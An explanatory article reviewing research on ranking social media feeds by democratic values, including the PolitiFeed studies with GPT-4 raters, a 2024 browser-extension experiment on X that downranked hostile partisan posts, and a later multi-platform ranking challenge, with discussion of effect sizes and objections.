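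In the commentary, Jia and 12 co-authors proposed giving algorithms objectives drawn from social science. The authors are listed alphabetically, so Jia's position does not indicate how much she contributed.

### From a survey to a ranking rule

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, put this proposal into practice. Jia and Michelle Lam, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, are equal first authors of the paper, which a computing journal published in 2024. A *societal objective function* is their name for an objective built in three steps:

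1. Choose a measure that social scientists have already tested. The team chose eight anti-democratic attitudes from a study led by Jan Voelkel, which tried 25 ways of reducing them on 32,059 people.
2. Turn the measure into a rating guide. The original survey asks what a person believes, while the guide asks what a post expresses.
3. Give an LLM the same guide as written instructions, and check its ratings against people's.

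Raters score a post from 1 (absent) to 3 (strongly present) on each attitude, so totals run from 8 to 24. The table shows the scores for an invented post by a supporter of a rival party: "Purple Party clowns are wrecking everything! Never work with them, and don't believe their good jobs numbers."

| Attitude | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | 3 |
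| Support for undemocratic practices | Giving up democratic principles to help one's party | 2 |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against opponents | 2 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Overlooking undemocratic acts to elect one's own side | 1 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working across parties | 3 |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | 1 |
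| Social distance | Avoiding personal contact with opponents | 1 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Doubting facts that favor the other party | 3 |
| **Total** | | **16** |

The first three scores follow detailed rules in the two papers, and the other five are judgments on the general scale. The post gets a 2 for violence even though it doesn't mention violence, because name-calling or exaggeration alone is enough for that score. A 3 requires support for violence together with name-calling and emotion or exaggeration. The rule has no score for a calm post that supports violence. The guide therefore measures hostile tone as well as anti-democratic content, and may miss politely worded threats to democracy.

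### Three studies with a mock feed

In March 2023, Jia and Lam's team recruited 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans for Study 1 and randomly assigned them to one of six versions of a mock website called PolitiFeed, or to no feed. Those with a feed read 60 real political posts from Facebook. Everyone then rated how warmly they felt towards each party on a feeling thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

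Three of the feeds used scores that two members of the team assigned by hand. One moved anti-democratic posts to the bottom, another replaced them with pro-democratic posts, and the third blurred them behind a warning that readers could click through. The table compares each group's hostility towards the other party with that of the group that saw a feed ranked by engagement.

| Condition | Difference in hostility (points) | Effect size (d) |
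|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.07 | 0.40 |
| Downranking | −4.97 | 0.25 |
| Chronological order | −4.82 | 0.23 |
| Removal and replacement | −4.48 | 0.20 |
| Content warnings | −3.21 (not significant) | 0.18 |
| Ideologically balanced | −0.95 (not significant) | 0.06 |

Downranking did no better than chronological order, which needs no AI, and people who saw no feed were the least hostile. These results suggest that engagement ranking made people more hostile, rather than democratic ranking making them less so. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that engagement ranking may pose the greatest risk. They argued that platforms want to curate feeds and that downranking lets them do so with less harm.

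The benefit was mainly among people with weak party loyalties. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. Participants spent about as long on the downranked feed as on the engagement feed and were at least as satisfied with it.

Content warnings raised concerns about free speech. Participants who saw them felt more threatened than those with any other feed (d = 0.57 to 0.77). According to the paper's summary, these concerns came from conservatives, but the evidence that the two parties reacted differently was weak (p = .06). Three of the four survey questions were about whether the platform had tried to manipulate users, pressure them or make a decision for them. Downranking may have caused less concern because users can see a warning but cannot easily tell that a post has moved.

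Study 2 tested whether GPT-4 could replace the human raters. On 200 posts that the team had not used to refine GPT-4's instructions, its ranking correlated at 0.75 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. GPT-4 did much worse on support for undemocratic practices. The human raters gave 99% of posts the lowest score for it, but GPT-4 matched their rating only 72.5% of the time. The rule that counts insults may have led GPT-4 to score posts too high on this measure.

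In Study 3, 558 new participants saw either the engagement feed or one of two downranked feeds, one scored by GPT-4 and the other by hand. The two downranked feeds reduced hostility by almost the same amount (d = 0.25 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for hand scoring). This replication considerably strengthens the evidence that downranking reduces hostility, because Study 1 allowed 21 comparisons between pairs of conditions, and on average about one would look significant by chance even if the feeds made no difference.

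PolitiFeed showed only political posts, and participants answered the survey right after reading them. The paper cites estimates that political posts make up about 6% of tweets and 2% of Facebook posts, so the authors expected a subtler effect on real feeds.

### The experiment on X

In the 2025 *Science* study, which Jia co-led, Piccardi and colleagues tested the idea on real feeds. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted X's "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server. An LLM then checked each political post for the same eight attitudes, which the team now called antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA), and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The invented post about the Purple Party expresses three, so it would have kept its position in the feed.

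The team ran two ten-day trials in parallel during the summer of 2024, with 1,256 participants across both. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension changed the treatment groups' feeds, moving flagged posts down in one trial and adding more of them in the other. The control groups kept their normal feeds.

Participants who saw fewer flagged posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. The 2024 preprint by Piccardi and colleagues gives more detail:

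| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (treatment and control) | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure, compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the trial | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

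The researchers detected the changes in anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but not in the survey after the trial.

Cutting exposure to hostile posts by 91% changed warmth by about as much as raising it by 23%. If each post did equal harm, the cut should have had a much larger effect. The first few hostile posts may cause most of the harm, or the added posts may have been unusually provocative because they came from other participants' feeds. The confidence intervals are also wide enough for the true effects to differ considerably.

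The preprint found no significant effect on engagement, but reports on the published version suggest a small drop. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, participants with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. Piccardi and colleagues released data that list the number of likes separately from the share of viewed posts that a user liked. A person who reads fewer posts may like fewer in total but a larger share of them, so a drop in likes does not necessarily mean people enjoyed the feed less.

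Lost time matters to a platform that sells advertising. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks and found that users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads.

### Three years of change in one week

Jia told Northeastern Global News that the two-point shift was "comparable in size to three years of change in the United States". The preprint's version of this comparison implies that Americans' feelings towards the other party cool by about 0.7 points a year. Three years is a fair central estimate but a very uncertain one, because at that rate the confidence interval for the group with fewer flagged posts runs from less than three months of change to almost six years.

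The comparison also covers only the size of the change. The national trend has built up over decades, while the experiment measured feelings one day after a week of altered feeds. Nobody checked whether the participants were still two points warmer a month later.

Two points is a small shift for an individual. Thermometer ratings in Study 1 had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If ratings on X varied as much, the effect size (d) would be about 0.1, less than half the effect on PolitiFeed. The shift equals three years of change in the national average mainly because that average moves slowly.

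### Reception and objections

*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, focused on the method. Researchers usually need a platform's permission to test its algorithm and rarely get it, and later changes to the platform can make the findings obsolete. Tucker and Allen saw the extension as one possible solution. Jia also emphasized this benefit, and the team has released the code for other researchers to use.

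A reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain called the study a direct challenge to research that Meta carried out with academics during the 2020 US election, in which switching users to a chronological feed had no significant effect on polarization. The two results are compatible, because a chronological feed can still contain many hostile posts. Meta's result is harder to reconcile with Study 1, where chronological order worked as well as downranking. PolitiFeed showed only political content, which may have exaggerated the benefit of both chronological order and downranking.

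The most difficult objection concerns who chooses the values. Bernstein and colleagues asked whether a single chief executive should decide which values shape a platform's discussions. They answered that feeds already promote values such as individual enjoyment, and that stating the values openly would let users, researchers and civil society argue about them. They also suggested giving users controls, such as an optional "prodemocratic feed" on a platform like Bluesky. Jia also hopes people will gain more control over their feeds. Optional feeds avoid imposing one view of democracy on everyone, but the most hostile users may be the least likely to choose them.

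Jia and Lam's team conceded that their method does not settle who should choose the values, and that bad actors could use it to spread harmful content. The trial on X that increased hostility shows this risk is real. They also noted that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, so a feed that only minimizes animosity could bury legitimate protest. They proposed balancing several values, but the experiments tested only one.

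Jia said the team was cautious in the X experiment because of concerns about censorship, and stressed that "We didn't remove anything". Readers could still find a downranked post by scrolling far enough. But a post's author may see little difference between downranking and removal, since participants saw 91% fewer flagged posts. The participants had agreed to the experiment. According to the preprint, 74.2% said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so a platform could probably do the same without its users' knowledge or consent and avoid complaints.

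The remaining objections are that the experiment was short and took place on one platform. All the participants were American partisans who used X on a computer during an election campaign. The researchers also excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledged these limits but pointed out that a platform could apply the ranking continuously, so the effect would not have to last after the treatment ended.

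### A longer test on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five other ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X. They extended the browser method that Jia helped develop to 9,386 people in a six-month experiment around the 2024 election. Bernstein, Saveski and Tucker are co-authors, but Jia is not.

Polarization fell by an average of 0.03 standard deviations across the five algorithms, on an index that combined thermometer ratings with questions about social distance. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points, compared with the 2.1-point shift on X. The X figure counts only feelings towards the other party, while a gap can also narrow because people cool towards their own. Feelings towards opponents may therefore have changed by even less than 1.5 points.

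The treatments also differed. Most of the new algorithms promoted or added constructive posts and did not target hostile ones. The one closest to the approach on X demoted toxic posts and promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion and curiosity. It reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, about as much as an algorithm that added news from reliable sources.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team argued in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that these algorithms would have larger effects if a platform adopted them. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. A platform-wide change would also give politicians and journalists a reason to write less divisive posts. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiment could not test them.

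The experiment supports the claim that a small effect can last for months while the new ranking stays in place, but not the post's further claim that changing an algorithm has permanent effects. Support for partisan violence did not change in the experiment, much as support for undemocratic practices had not changed in Study 1. Reducing dislike of political opponents may do little by itself to strengthen democratic principles.

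The effect on engagement varied by platform. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, and the team could not explain the pattern. Users also reported slightly worse experiences overall.

Some newer projects avoid browser extensions by using Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University (2026) described an eight-week experiment on Bluesky with 2,000 American partisans, in which more diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. Members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let Bluesky users choose or create feeds of this kind, much as the 2023 commentary suggested.
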